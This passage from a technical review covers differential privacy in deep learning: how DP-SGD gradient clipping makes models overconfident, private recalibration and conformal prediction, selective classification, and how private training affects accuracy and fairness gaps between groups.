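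They also tested whether hard examples hold confidence down. They took 1,536 SNLI examples, gave about 10% of them wrong labels, and recorded how often clipping affected each example. About 15% of the set had correct labels but needed clipping more than 375 times in 10,000 steps. Once the mislabelled examples were gone, removing this hard group as well raised the ECE of an *unclipped* model from 0.032 to 0.057, and the share of predictions with more than 93% confidence from about 23% to over 53%. Removing the hard examples thus had some of the same effect as clipping them. A clipped model trained on the same remaining examples was much more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.149, presumably because clipping also reduces the influence of the moderately hard examples among them.

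The measurements also help explain why the clipping threshold C has only a weak effect on MNLI. For some of the examples clipped most often, the estimated gradients averaged between about 430 and 820 in size. Raising C from 0.1 to 10 would make little difference to examples like these.

The study has two limitations as evidence about DP-SGD. First, the clipped models used learning rates 10 and 50 times as high as the unclipped model, which cannot train stably at such rates, and they moved further from the pretrained model. The unclipped model reached the lower training loss, so slower progress does not explain its lower confidence well, but the learning rate may still have had some influence. Second, Gollapudi and colleagues report calibration only for zeroth-order training. When they clipped ordinary gradients, accuracy changed much less (88.2% at best, against 87.8% without clipping), so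 the effect on confidence might differ too.

### The convergence analysis

Bu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that clipping matters and noise does not. They study the limit in which training takes infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Over a stretch of training with a fixed total length s (the number of steps times the learning rate η), the gradients add up to a definite amount. The noise largely cancels itself out, and the variance of its sum is

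η · s · σ²C²/n²,

where n is the number of training examples. As η shrinks to zero, so does the variance, and the model follows the same path as it would without noise.

This calculation keeps σ fixed while the number of steps grows. For a fixed privacy budget, σ² must grow in proportion to the number of steps, s/η, which cancels the factor η and leaves the variance constant. The noise therefore vanishes only if the privacy guarantee is lost. Bu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit by noting that noise will affect convergence when the learning rate is not small.

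The analysis of clipping uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix H that measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. If x lists how the loss changes with each prediction, the loss without clipping falls at the rate xHxᵀ. This rate is never negative, so the loss never rises. Clipping multiplies H by a diagonal matrix of clipping factors, which can make the rate negative, so the loss can rise.

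The paper's appendix works through a case with two training examples, H = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and x = (1, −2). Without clipping, the loss falls at a rate of 5. If clipping shortens the second example's gradient to a tenth of its length and leaves the first unchanged, the loss rises at a rate of 0.4, because the clipped step lowers the first example's loss but raises the second's by more.

None of this proves that clipping causes miscalibration. Bu and colleagues show that if the training loss converges under ordinary clipping of the whole gradient, it converges to zero, just as it does without clipping. A model with zero log loss is 100% confident in every training label, so at that point it is equally overconfident with or without clipping. Any difference in calibration has to arise before the loss reaches zero, and private training usually stops long before then. The proof also assumes that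 the network can fit every training label separately, whereas in the one-weight example, inputs with conflicting labels have to share a prediction. Bu and colleagues leave the connection with calibration to future research.

### Global clipping as a test

The analysis led Bu and colleagues to propose global clipping, which uses a second threshold Z, larger than the clipping threshold C. DP-SGD then multiplies every gradient no longer than Z by the same factor, C/Z, and discards any longer one. No example can contribute more than C, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee as standard clipping.

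With C = 1 and Z = 5, global clipping turns the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4) from the earlier example into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.06, −0.08). Their average, (0.33, 0.36), points in the same direction as the original average. In the one-weight model, confidence settles at the correct 80% whenever Z is at least 0.8. If Z is lower, global clipping discards the gradients of the confident mistakes once p exceeds Z, and confidence climbs towards 100%.

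These are the results of Bu and colleagues. The first two models trained from scratch, and the third is the partly fine-tuned BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary clipping | Accuracy, global clipping | ECE, non-private | ECE, ordinary clipping | ECE, global clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 95% | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| SNLI | 74.1% | 73.1% | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.176 |

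Both private versions add the same amount of noise, so the difference in ECE must come from the clipping, though not necessarily from the removal of bias. On CIFAR-10, C was 1.5 and Z was 75, so global clipping shrank every gradient to a fiftieth of its length or less, while the learning rate stayed the same. The model may have been less confident simply because it had learned less, which would fit its lower accuracy.

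In the more informative SNLI experiment, Bu and colleagues used ordinary clipping for about 95% of training and switched to global clipping for the last 2,500 steps. Test log loss fell from 1.79 to 1.08 after the switch, while continued training with ordinary clipping did not reduce it. Since accuracy was slightly lower with global clipping, the model must have improved mainly by becoming less confident in its mistakes, as expected from the balance argument. On Zhang and colleagues' text tasks, however, global clipping barely changed ECE.

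### Whether noise contributes

Noise, as well as clipping, appears to affect a model's confidence. ECE rose on both SUN397 and Food101 when Zhang and colleagues added noise by reducing ε from 8 to 3. They list the same clipping threshold (C = 1), learning rate and number of passes for both budgets, so the extra noise is the only apparent difference.

Partohaghighi and colleagues likewise varied ε by changing only the noise multiplier. As ECE on MNIST rose, DP-SGD's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 94.0%, so the noise may have affected calibration by making the model less accurate. Their comparison of clipping methods does not support the balance argument. Under that argument, automatic clipping should produce the most overconfidence because it rescales every gradient to nearly the same length, but its ECE at the strictest budget was 0.031, compared with 0.034 for ordinary DP-SGD. The difference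 is within the variation between runs, and MNIST has few ambiguous digits that could reveal overconfidence.

Noise could also raise confidence indirectly, by causing more clipping. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned vision transformers on SUN397 and other datasets and found that stricter privacy can call for a *higher* threshold. This is surprising, because a higher threshold means more noise. Their formula for the threshold that minimises the error in one step is, apart from special cases,

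C* = N·G / (N·N + σ²d),

where G is the sum of the original gradients that exceed the threshold, N is the sum of their directions (each with length 1), and d is the number of parameters. More noise lowers C*, but longer gradients raise it. Rehn and colleagues attribute their result to the gradients. On a harder problem, which strict privacy creates, more examples keep long gradients, and a low threshold suppresses the very examples that the model still has to learn. At a fixed threshold, then, extra noise may leave more hard examples for clipping to discount. This could explain the SUN397 result, although Rehn and colleagues measured accuracy and not calibration.

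Two other studies offer only indirect evidence. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compares DP-SGD with clipping alone for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Noise raised the validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, both with automatic clipping and at thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10, but the gaps narrowed later in training. A higher loss early on may only mean that the model has learned less, not that it is overconfident. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) reports that clipping changes how much information individual CIFAR-10 images contribute to a model, whereas noise has no visible effect. It cites Bu and colleagues for the claim that only clipping affects calibration, but does not test it.

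None of these studies measured ECE for all four combinations of clipping and noise on one task, with a well-tuned learning rate for each. That experiment would show how much noise adds to the overconfidence caused by clipping, and whether it does so only by making more gradients large enough to be clipped.

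## Correcting the confidence of a private model

A developer can correct a model's confidence after training without changing DP-SGD. In the broadest comparison of remedies, this cut average ECE by half or more and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, while two changes to the training method reduced ECE much less. The correction makes confidence better calibrated on average, but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

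### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both corrections take the scores z that a finished model computes for an input and adjust them before softmax turns them into probabilities:

- temperature scaling: softmax(z / T)
- Platt scaling: softmax(Wz + b)

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves the scores closer together and lowers confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67% at T = 1 and 51% at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's predictions and accuracy do not change.

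Platt scaling multiplies the scores by a matrix W and adds a list of offsets b. Because it can treat each class differently, it can also change the prediction. W and b together contain 12 numbers for three classes and about 158,000 for 397 classes. A lighter version uses only the diagonal of W and the offsets b, which reduces the total for 397 classes to 794.

In both cases the developer chooses the numbers that give the lowest log loss on held-out data. Because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, an overconfident model usually ends up with a temperature well above 1.

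### Fitting the correction privately

The held-out examples are as sensitive as the rest, so the correction needs privacy protection too. Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Split the sensitive data at random into 90% for training and 10% for recalibration.
2. Fine-tune the model with DP-SGD on the 90%.
3. Freeze the model and run DP-SGD on the other 10% to fit T, or W and b.

Each run of DP-SGD satisfies the same (ε, δ) guarantee, and so does the combined result, because each example appears in only one of the two parts. If both runs used the same data, the simplest accounting rule would give a combined guarantee of (2ε, 2δ).

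If the extra example is in the recalibration part, it does not affect the model, and the recalibration guarantee bounds its effect on T. If it is in the training part, it can affect T only through the model. For any fixed draw of the recalibration noise, T is a fixed function of the model, so every set of final outcomes corresponds to a set of models. The training guarantee bounds how much the probability of that set can change. The argument requires a split that does not depend on the data, so a developer could not, for example, reserve the hardest examples for recalibration.

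Clipping could in principle bias the temperature just as it biases the model. For one example, the gradient of the log loss with respect to T is

(z_y − z̄) / T²,

where z_y is the score of the true class and z̄ is the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues start from T = 1 with a clipping threshold of 10, so clipping affects only examples whose true class scores more than 10 below the average. As T rises, the gradients shrink further. They also fix the number of passes in advance, because trying several settings on the held-out data would leak information.

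*Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) had already made temperature scaling private for a different problem, adapting a model to new kinds of data held in several databases. Its method adds noise to each database's total log loss at a series of trial temperatures and uses the noisy losses to narrow down T. Zhang and colleagues proposed the version that uses DP-SGD to correct a privately trained model, although Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration*, credit it to Bu and colleagues.

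### How the remedies compare

Zhang and colleagues compared both corrections with two changes to training, global clipping and DP-SGLD. Global clipping shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor. DP-SGLD, a Langevin-style method that Knolle and colleagues had proposed to improve calibration, uses the training noise to sample many plausible parameter settings instead of settling on a single best one. These are the results for three of the seven tasks at ε = 8.

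| Method | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | QNLI accuracy | QNLI ECE | Food101 accuracy | Food101 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, uncorrected | 82.8% | 0.166 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 75.8% | 0.154 |
| DP-SGLD | 71.9% | 0.263 | 77.9% | 0.214 | 64.8% | 0.242 |
| Global clipping | 82.4% | 0.167 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.102 |
| Private temperature scaling | 82.6% | 0.085 | 84.6% | 0.092 | 75.4% | 0.054 |
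| Private Platt scaling | 82.6% | 0.049 | 84.6% | 0.031 | 75.4% | 0.055 |
| Non-private, uncorrected | 86.4% | 0.070 | 91.4% | 0.028 | 82.5% | 0.035 |

DP-SGLD was less accurate and worse calibrated than ordinary DP-SGD on all seven tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran it with settings that Knolle and colleagues had suggested for much simpler problems, so the poor results may be due more to the settings than to the method. Global clipping helped somewhat on images, but on SUN397 it lowered ECE only from 0.130 to 0.113 and reduced accuracy by six percentage points.

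The small loss of accuracy with temperature scaling, at most one percentage point (on SUN397), comes entirely from training on 90% of the data. The published accuracy for Platt scaling matches that for temperature scaling on every task, even though Platt scaling can change predictions. The Platt scaling figures may have been measured before the correction, in which case its effect on accuracy is unknown.

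Zhang and colleagues report an average 3.1-fold reduction in ECE. This figure combines the two methods, and their results give average reductions of about 2.3-fold for temperature scaling and 3.9-fold for Platt scaling. Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to CIFAR-10, where Platt scaling reduced an already modest ECE from 0.090 to 0.012. The private models' mean ECE over the seven tasks falls from 0.132 to 0.066 with temperature scaling and to 0.048 with Platt scaling.

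Private models with a fitted temperature appear to be about as well calibrated as the uncorrected non-private models, which average 0.064. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated only the private models. The row for non-private temperature scaling in their results refers to a *private* model whose temperature they fitted without DP. Recalibration would probably have improved the non-private models as well, since Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling greatly reduces the calibration error of ordinary networks. Testing whether privacy still harms calibration when developers correct both models would require holding out 10% of the data for the non-private model too and fitting its temperature in the same way.

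### What a single temperature cannot correct

Fitting the temperature privately calibrates a private model almost as well as fitting it without privacy. On the text tasks, private and non-private temperature scaling of the same private model give identical ECEs to four decimal places, and on the image tasks at ε = 8 they differ by 0.0001. Noise has little effect because temperature scaling estimates only one number from thousands of examples. With a batch of 2,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and a clipping threshold of 10, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.005. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used, noise of that size moves T by about 0.0005 per step.

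Privacy noise in the recalibration step therefore cannot explain the ECE of 0.085 that remains on MNLI. If both fits converged, the remaining error must arise because no single temperature suits all inputs.

The one-weight model of clipping shows how this can happen, because clear and ambiguous inputs end up with similarly high confidence. With C = 0.1, correcting its probabilities would take a temperature of 6.5 for inputs with 60% positive labels, 2.6 for inputs with 80%, and 1.8 for inputs with 95%. A single temperature between these values leaves the ambiguous inputs overconfident and the clear ones underconfident. In this model, clipping adds nearly the same amount to every score, about log(1/C) = 2.3, so the right correction would be to subtract a constant in the direction of the predicted class rather than divide the score, as temperature scaling does.

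The form of the correction also seems to matter. On MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, Platt scaling reached a much lower ECE than temperature scaling with the same privacy budget and the same amount of held-out data. But its extra flexibility can be a drawback when there are many classes, because estimating hundreds or thousands of parameters from noisy gradients is much harder than estimating one. On SUN397 at ε = 3, Platt scaling left ECE at 0.283, slightly above the uncorrected model's 0.281, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.018. Platt scaling looks like the better choice for a handful of classes and temperature scaling for hundreds, although these results come from single models and may vary between runs.

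A temperature also suits the dataset it was fitted on better than others. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls poor transfer a significant drawback of temperature scaling and proposes training the model and its temperatures together. When Zhang and colleagues tested on related datasets, both private corrections lowered ECE in all nine cases but often left it high. On HANS, temperature scaling lowered the MNLI model's ECE from 0.479 to 0.354, and the model's accuracy was only 52%. A hospital that starts using a new scanner would need labelled X-rays from it to check the correction.

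In text generation, private fine-tuning causes problems besides overconfidence. Ramesh and colleagues found that it flattened GPT-J's distribution over the next token and, on unfamiliar articles, changed the order of the tokens. Temperature scaling can sharpen the distribution but cannot restore the order. Even when they generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, an automatic checker found only 31.6% of the ε = 8 model's claims about recent AI topics correct, compared with 37.7% for the non-private model.

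### Recalibration across many devices

Sometimes the held-out data are spread across many phones or hospitals and cannot leave them. Maddock and colleagues studied this setting under a stricter privacy guarantee, which covers everything a user contributes instead of a single example. In their version of temperature scaling, each device fits its own temperature and sends it to a server. The server averages the clipped temperatures and adds noise, and the process repeats over several rounds.

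They compared temperature scaling with methods that estimate more parameters, on seven datasets in which most devices held only a few of the classes. They measured classwise ECE, which is the calibration error calculated separately for each class and then averaged. At ε = 1, temperature scaling reduced classwise ECE from 8.1% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.94% to 0.35% on CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperatures without DP reduced it to 2.4% on CIFAR-10. On the other five datasets it changed little or not at all, in some cases because the model was already well calibrated. On all seven datasets, a correction that used a small neural network was worse than no correction.

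Temperature scaling was not always the best private method. On CIFAR-10, a method that blends each of the model's probabilities with the observed frequency in its bin reached 3.1%. Maddock and colleagues still recommend temperature scaling under DP because it was reliable across datasets and cannot reduce accuracy. They trained the models without DP, so their experiments show that recalibration can withstand strong privacy noise, but not that it corrects the overconfidence caused by DP-SGD.

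### Prediction sets with a private threshold

Conformal prediction is an alternative to correcting the probabilities. It outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and it works for any model, even a badly calibrated one. For each held-out example, the developer computes a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the true class. The developer then chooses a threshold ŝ just high enough to cover about 90% of these scores. For a new input, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − ŝ.

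Training the model privately does not protect the held-out examples, since the threshold could be exactly one patient's score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, therefore sort the scores into m bins and choose a bin edge at random, strongly favouring edges near the target. A random choice can land too low, so they compensate by aiming higher than 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. Their target is

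(n + 1)(1 − α) / (n(1 − γα)) + (2 / (εn)) · log(m / (γα)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer can choose to keep the sets small.

Privacy makes the prediction sets larger but preserves the promised coverage rate. How much larger they get depends mainly on n, the number of held-out examples. For a 90% guarantee at ε = 1, with 1,000 bins and γ = 0.01, the target coverage is 90.4% with 10,000 held-out examples and 95.8% with 500. With 200, the formula gives a target above 100%, and the sets may have to include nearly every label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the method on chest X-rays of three patients with viral pneumonia. The most probable diagnosis was wrong for two of them, but the sets included the right one for all three.

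Later work tries to make the prediction sets smaller. Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, find the threshold with a noisy binary search and report smaller sets at the same target rate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, attribute large sets mainly to splitting the data, which leaves fewer examples for each step. They instead train the model and choose the threshold on the same examples, so the two steps must share one privacy budget.

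Their argument is that, under DP, adding the new input to the training data would hardly change the model, so scores on the training data can stand in for scores on new data. But the resulting guarantee is weak at common values of ε. To ensure an error rate of at most α, the basic version of the method, whose threshold is not yet private, has to target an error rate of e^(−ε)(α − δ). For α = 10%, that is about 3.7% at ε = 1 but only 0.003% at ε = 8, which would put almost every label in the prediction set. The fully private version requires additional assumptions for exact coverage.

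The 90% rate is also an average over all inputs. It can be higher for easy X-rays and lower for difficult ones.

### Declining doubtful cases

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Temperature scaling helps if the cutoff is a fixed confidence level. A hospital that accepts every reading with at least 90% confidence will accept fewer wrong ones after the correction. If the hospital instead sends the least confident half of the readings to a radiologist, temperature scaling makes little difference because it hardly changes their order by confidence. With two classes, it cannot change that order at all. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that corrections that preserve this order cannot bring a model closer to the ideal of declining its wrong answers first. In its experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not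 ranking.

Rabanser and colleagues looked for a better signal than final confidence. Their preferred method saves checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) during a single training run. It then rejects inputs on which the checkpoints often disagree with the final prediction, giving later checkpoints more weight. This uses no additional privacy budget because the DP-SGD guarantee already covers every checkpoint.

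They measured the share of inputs a private model could answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that answers all of them. The table gives averages over five runs with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

| Dataset | Confidence, ε = 7 | Checkpoints, ε = 7 | Confidence, ε = 1 | Checkpoints, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 83% | 86% | 65% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 26% | 0% | 4% |
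| SVHN (house numbers) | 74% | 78% | 49% | 59% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 90% | 93% | 13% | 30% |

Checkpoints helped most under strict privacy, but even then the model had to leave 70% of the traffic signs and nearly all of the CIFAR-10 photographs unclassified. A good pretrained model should leave fewer images unclassified because it loses much less accuracy under DP. Rabanser and colleagues do not describe any pretraining, and their CIFAR-10 results look like those of a network trained from scratch.

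Averaging several separately trained models is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but it works poorly under DP. If five models train on the same data, each can use only about ε/√5, or roughly 3.1 when the total ε is 7. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the study, tested giving each model a separate part of the data instead. Each model can then use the full ε, as with recalibration on held-out data, but it trains on far fewer examples. The resulting group was less accurate and worse at choosing which inputs to decline than models that shared the data.

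It is less certain how much of the damage comes from privacy itself rather than from lower accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compare each model with an ideal one of equal accuracy that answers all its correct cases first, and measure the area between their accuracy curves. On CIFAR-10, this area grew from 0.019 without DP to 0.205 at ε = 1 when they used confidence to choose which inputs to answer. But lower accuracy can also increase the area. If a model with accuracy a declines inputs at random, the expected area is −a · log a, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. Part of the increase may therefore reflect lower accuracy. Comparing models of equal accuracy would avoid this problem, but stopping the less private models early to match accuracy also reduces the privacy budget they use, so they would no longer have the intended values of ε.

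## What it means for private training to be unfair to a group

A private model can be accurate on average, and well calibrated after a correction, while working badly for one group of people. Privacy may not be the cause, because many models trained without it also work better for some groups than for others. Researchers disagree about how often private training widens such gaps, partly because they use different measures and choose training settings differently.

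### Existing gaps, wider gaps and added losses

A group gap is the difference in some measure, such as accuracy, between two groups within one model. The disparate impact of privacy is how much larger that gap is in the private model than in the non-private one.

Suppose DP lowers a diagnostic model's accuracy from 95% to 92% for a majority group and from 85% to 75% for a minority group. The non-private model already has a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups. DP widens it to 17, so the disparate impact of privacy is the 7 points it adds. This equals the difference between the minority's 10-point drop in accuracy and the majority's 3-point drop.

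A hospital deciding whether to use the private model should consider the whole 17-point gap, whatever caused it. Someone judging DP as a method should look at the 7 points due to DP. Neither figure shows how much accuracy each group lost. If privacy had reduced both groups' accuracy to 60%, the gap would have been zero even though both groups were worse off.

The result also depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. In the example, the majority's error rate rises from 5% to 8% and the minority's from 15% to 25%. The ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's rises only from 3.0 to 3.1, so by this measure privacy barely changed the disparity. If privacy had multiplied both error rates by 1.6, the ratio would have stayed at 3.0 while the gap grew from 10 to 16 points. A wider gap may therefore mean only that the model got worse in general and that one group had more errors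 to begin with. The difference is still the better guide to harm, because privacy causes 10 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 minority patients and 3 per 100 majority patients.

### Excessive risk

Theoretical work usually measures the added loss instead of the lost accuracy. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, define the excessive risk of group a as

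R_a = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a).

D_a is the group's part of the training data, and L is the average loss on it. θ̃ denotes the private model's parameters, θ* the parameters that minimise the loss over the whole dataset, and E the average over the randomness of private training. Tran and colleagues call private training perfectly fair when every group's excessive risk equals that of the whole population. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, compare two groups directly, using |R_a − R_b|. Because of the absolute value, a gap of a given size counts as equally unfair whether the majority or the minority has the higher excessive risk.

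The excessive risk of the whole dataset cannot be negative, because no parameters have a lower loss on it than θ*. But θ* is a compromise between groups, so a private model may happen to have a lower loss on one of them, which makes that group's excessive risk negative.

Excessive risk can also differ between groups when private training does not change their accuracy, because loss depends on confidence. In the one-weight model, clipping at C = 0.1 raises confidence from 80% to 97.5% for ambiguous inputs and from 95% to 99.5% for clear ones, without changing accuracy. If each type of input were a separate group with its own weight, the excessive risk would be 0.26 for the ambiguous group and 0.07 for the clear one.

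For a large neural network, nobody can find θ* exactly, so researchers compare the private model with one trained without DP. If the non-private model has memorised its training labels, its training loss is close to zero for every group. Excessive risk on the training data then nearly equals the private model's loss, so it includes any difference in difficulty between groups that would exist without DP. Measuring excessive risk on held-out data avoids this problem.

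### Measures that can disagree

The experiments below use five measures of a group gap.

| Measure | Difference between groups in |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | the share of predictions that are correct |
| AUC gap | the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one from the same group |
| Demographic parity difference | the share of people who receive a positive prediction |
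| Equalized odds difference | the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever differs more |
| Predictive parity difference | the share of positive predictions that are correct |

All of them are zero when the model treats the groups equally in the relevant sense. Exact equality is sometimes impossible, although the differences can still be small. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 proof by Rachel Cummings and colleagues that a classifier with δ = 0 cannot guarantee exactly equal true positive rates, because the rates would have to be equal both for a dataset and for the same dataset with one record changed.

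Apart from AUC, these measures all depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the model predicts the positive class. Suppose a lender uses a model to score two groups of four loan applicants. In each group, the two who would repay score 0.8 and 0.6, and the two who would default score 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, every decision is correct. If private training lowers each score in the second group by 0.15, to 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, the lender wrongly rejects the applicant who now scores 0.45.

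The accuracy gap and the demographic parity difference are now both 25 percentage points. The equalized odds difference is 50 points because the lender accepts only half of the second group's good applicants. The AUC gap is zero because the order within each group has not changed, and the predictive parity difference is zero because everyone the lender accepts will repay. A threshold of 0.42 would make all eight decisions correct again. An accuracy gap without an AUC gap may therefore be easy to repair, but it harms people until the threshold changes.

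### The case that poor settings caused the harm

In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups, and several later studies found the same. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argued that such studies had mostly taken a model with settings tuned for non-private training and applied DP-SGD, changing little else. If those settings work poorly for private training, they may be the cause of the reported harm, rather than privacy itself.

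They tested this on five tables of personal data: two from the American Community Survey (ACS), for predicting employment and income; LSAC, for predicting who passes the bar exam; Adult, for income; and Compas, for re-arrest. The groups were combinations of race and sex, and each gap was the largest difference between any two groups. They searched over learning rates, network depths and other settings for the highest overall AUC, once without DP and once with it. They then trained three models ten times each: the best non-private model, the same configuration with DP-SGD, and the best private configuration.

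| Dataset | AUC gap, non-private | AUC gap, private untuned | AUC gap, private tuned | Demographic parity difference, non-private | Demographic parity difference, private untuned | Demographic parity difference, private tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.532 | 0.315 |
| ACS Income | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 | 0.422 | 0.611 | 0.256 |
| LSAC | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.169 |
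| Adult | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.275 | 0.468 | 0.238 |
| Compas | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 | 0.510 | 0.332 | 0.369 |

The tuned private model has a smaller demographic parity difference than the non-private model on all five datasets, and a smaller AUC gap on three. Its overall AUC is within 0.014 of the non-private model's on every dataset except LSAC. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DP does not systematically widen these gaps once developers tune for it.

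Even the untuned private models did not do consistent harm, so the conclusion rests on a weaker premise than it suggests. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these results with significance tests in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. They compared gaps in AUC, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity on each dataset, and found that untuned DP made only 7 of 20 gaps significantly worse. Tuning removed five of the seven, but four of those five were on ACS Income. On Adult, the AUC gap stayed larger than without privacy even after tuning. The untuned Compas model had an overall AUC of only 0.535, barely better than guessing, which probably explains its small demographic parity difference.

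Chance also strongly affects the gap between the best and worst of many small groups. The listed test set for the ACS Employment data includes only 16 Native Hawaiian women, so one changed prediction moves their accuracy by about six percentage points. The subgroup results also suggest that the three models did not share a test set. The published accuracy, true positive rate and true negative rate for these women are consistent only if about 62% of those tested had jobs in the non-private case and 50% in the tuned private case. Repeating the training ten times does not remove this kind of variation.

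### The retest on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues then ran their own experiments, comparing two groups in each dataset and using the same budget, ε = 5, for tuned and untuned private models. They kept Adult, LSAC and Compas, grouped by sex, and ACS Employment, grouped by whether people had difficulty seeing. They also added two image datasets, CelebA and MNIST. On CelebA, the model classified faces as male or female, and the groups were people with and without glasses. On MNIST, they removed about 90% of the training images of the digit 8 and compared accuracy on eights and twos.

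The team trained small networks from scratch, with three linear layers for tabular data and two convolutional layers for images. They tried 128 non-private and 384 private hyperparameter settings on the three smaller tabular datasets, and sampled 50 and 150, respectively, on the other datasets. Even the untuned private model used its best clipping threshold, so its remaining disadvantage came from the other hyperparameters.

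The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points. Its two halves describe different sets of models, one chosen for overall accuracy and the other for overall AUC.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap, non-private | Accuracy gap, private untuned | Accuracy gap, private tuned | AUC gap, non-private | AUC gap, private untuned | AUC gap, private tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
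| Compas | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| ACS Employment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 0.033 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

LSAC is left out because the paper reports an accuracy gap of 9.2 points for the tuned model but also states that tuning narrowed the gap from 2.2 points. One of these figures is probably missing a digit.

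Private training often did harm on one measure but not on another. Untuned DP significantly widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap on Adult, and the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap on ACS Employment. On Adult, this may be because only 12% of the women earn more than $50,000, compared with 31% of the men. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for 88% of the women and 69% of the men, a gap of 19 points, although its demographic parity difference would be zero. A private model that predicts low incomes slightly more often therefore widens the accuracy gap without ranking anyone worse.

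Compas gives a stronger example. Without tuning, private training lowered the model's accuracy from 65.3% to 54.6%, and in at least one run the model predicted no re-arrests. Its accuracy gap more than doubled, but its demographic parity difference fell from 0.264 to 0.050 and its equalized odds difference from 0.244 to 0.073. Tuning restored accuracy to 64.8% and closed the accuracy gap, but the other two differences rose to at least their non-private levels. Tuning therefore made the private model fairer by accuracy gap and less fair by the other two measures.

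Tuning raised overall accuracy on every dataset but did not reliably reduce gaps between groups. Untuned DP made fairness significantly worse in 29 of 65 overlapping comparisons, and tuning eliminated the significant worsening in nine of them. Tuning helped most on Compas and improved no fairness measure on ACS Employment. On MNIST, overall accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.9% while the accuracy gap grew by about three points. Tuning for the best average can favour settings that improve accuracy on the common digits but not on the rare one.

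The significance tests are lenient, since each compares five runs with five others, the runs share most of their training data, and the team did not correct for the number of tests. Even so, 29 of the 65 comparisons were significant, when only about three would have been by chance if privacy had no effect. The size of the changes is a bigger concern, because a significant change can be as small as the 0.7 points on Adult.

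The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that tuning helped on Compas but did not remove every harm. They reached opposite results about the AUC gap on ACS Employment, but one compared combinations of race and sex and the other compared people by eyesight. Whether private training is unfair on a given dataset can depend on which groups are compared.

Demelius and colleagues also examined settings other than the best one in each search. Private models with similarly high accuracy had similar accuracy gaps, so choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would probably have helped little. Copying settings from accurate non-private models made the gap much less predictable, which is a good reason to tune private models directly, even if tuning does not close the gap.

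### The privacy cost of tuning

Reusing settings chosen without DP still leaks information about the data used to choose them. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, trained a simple classifier on 40 points and then added eight outliers. Adding them changed the best value of one setting, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

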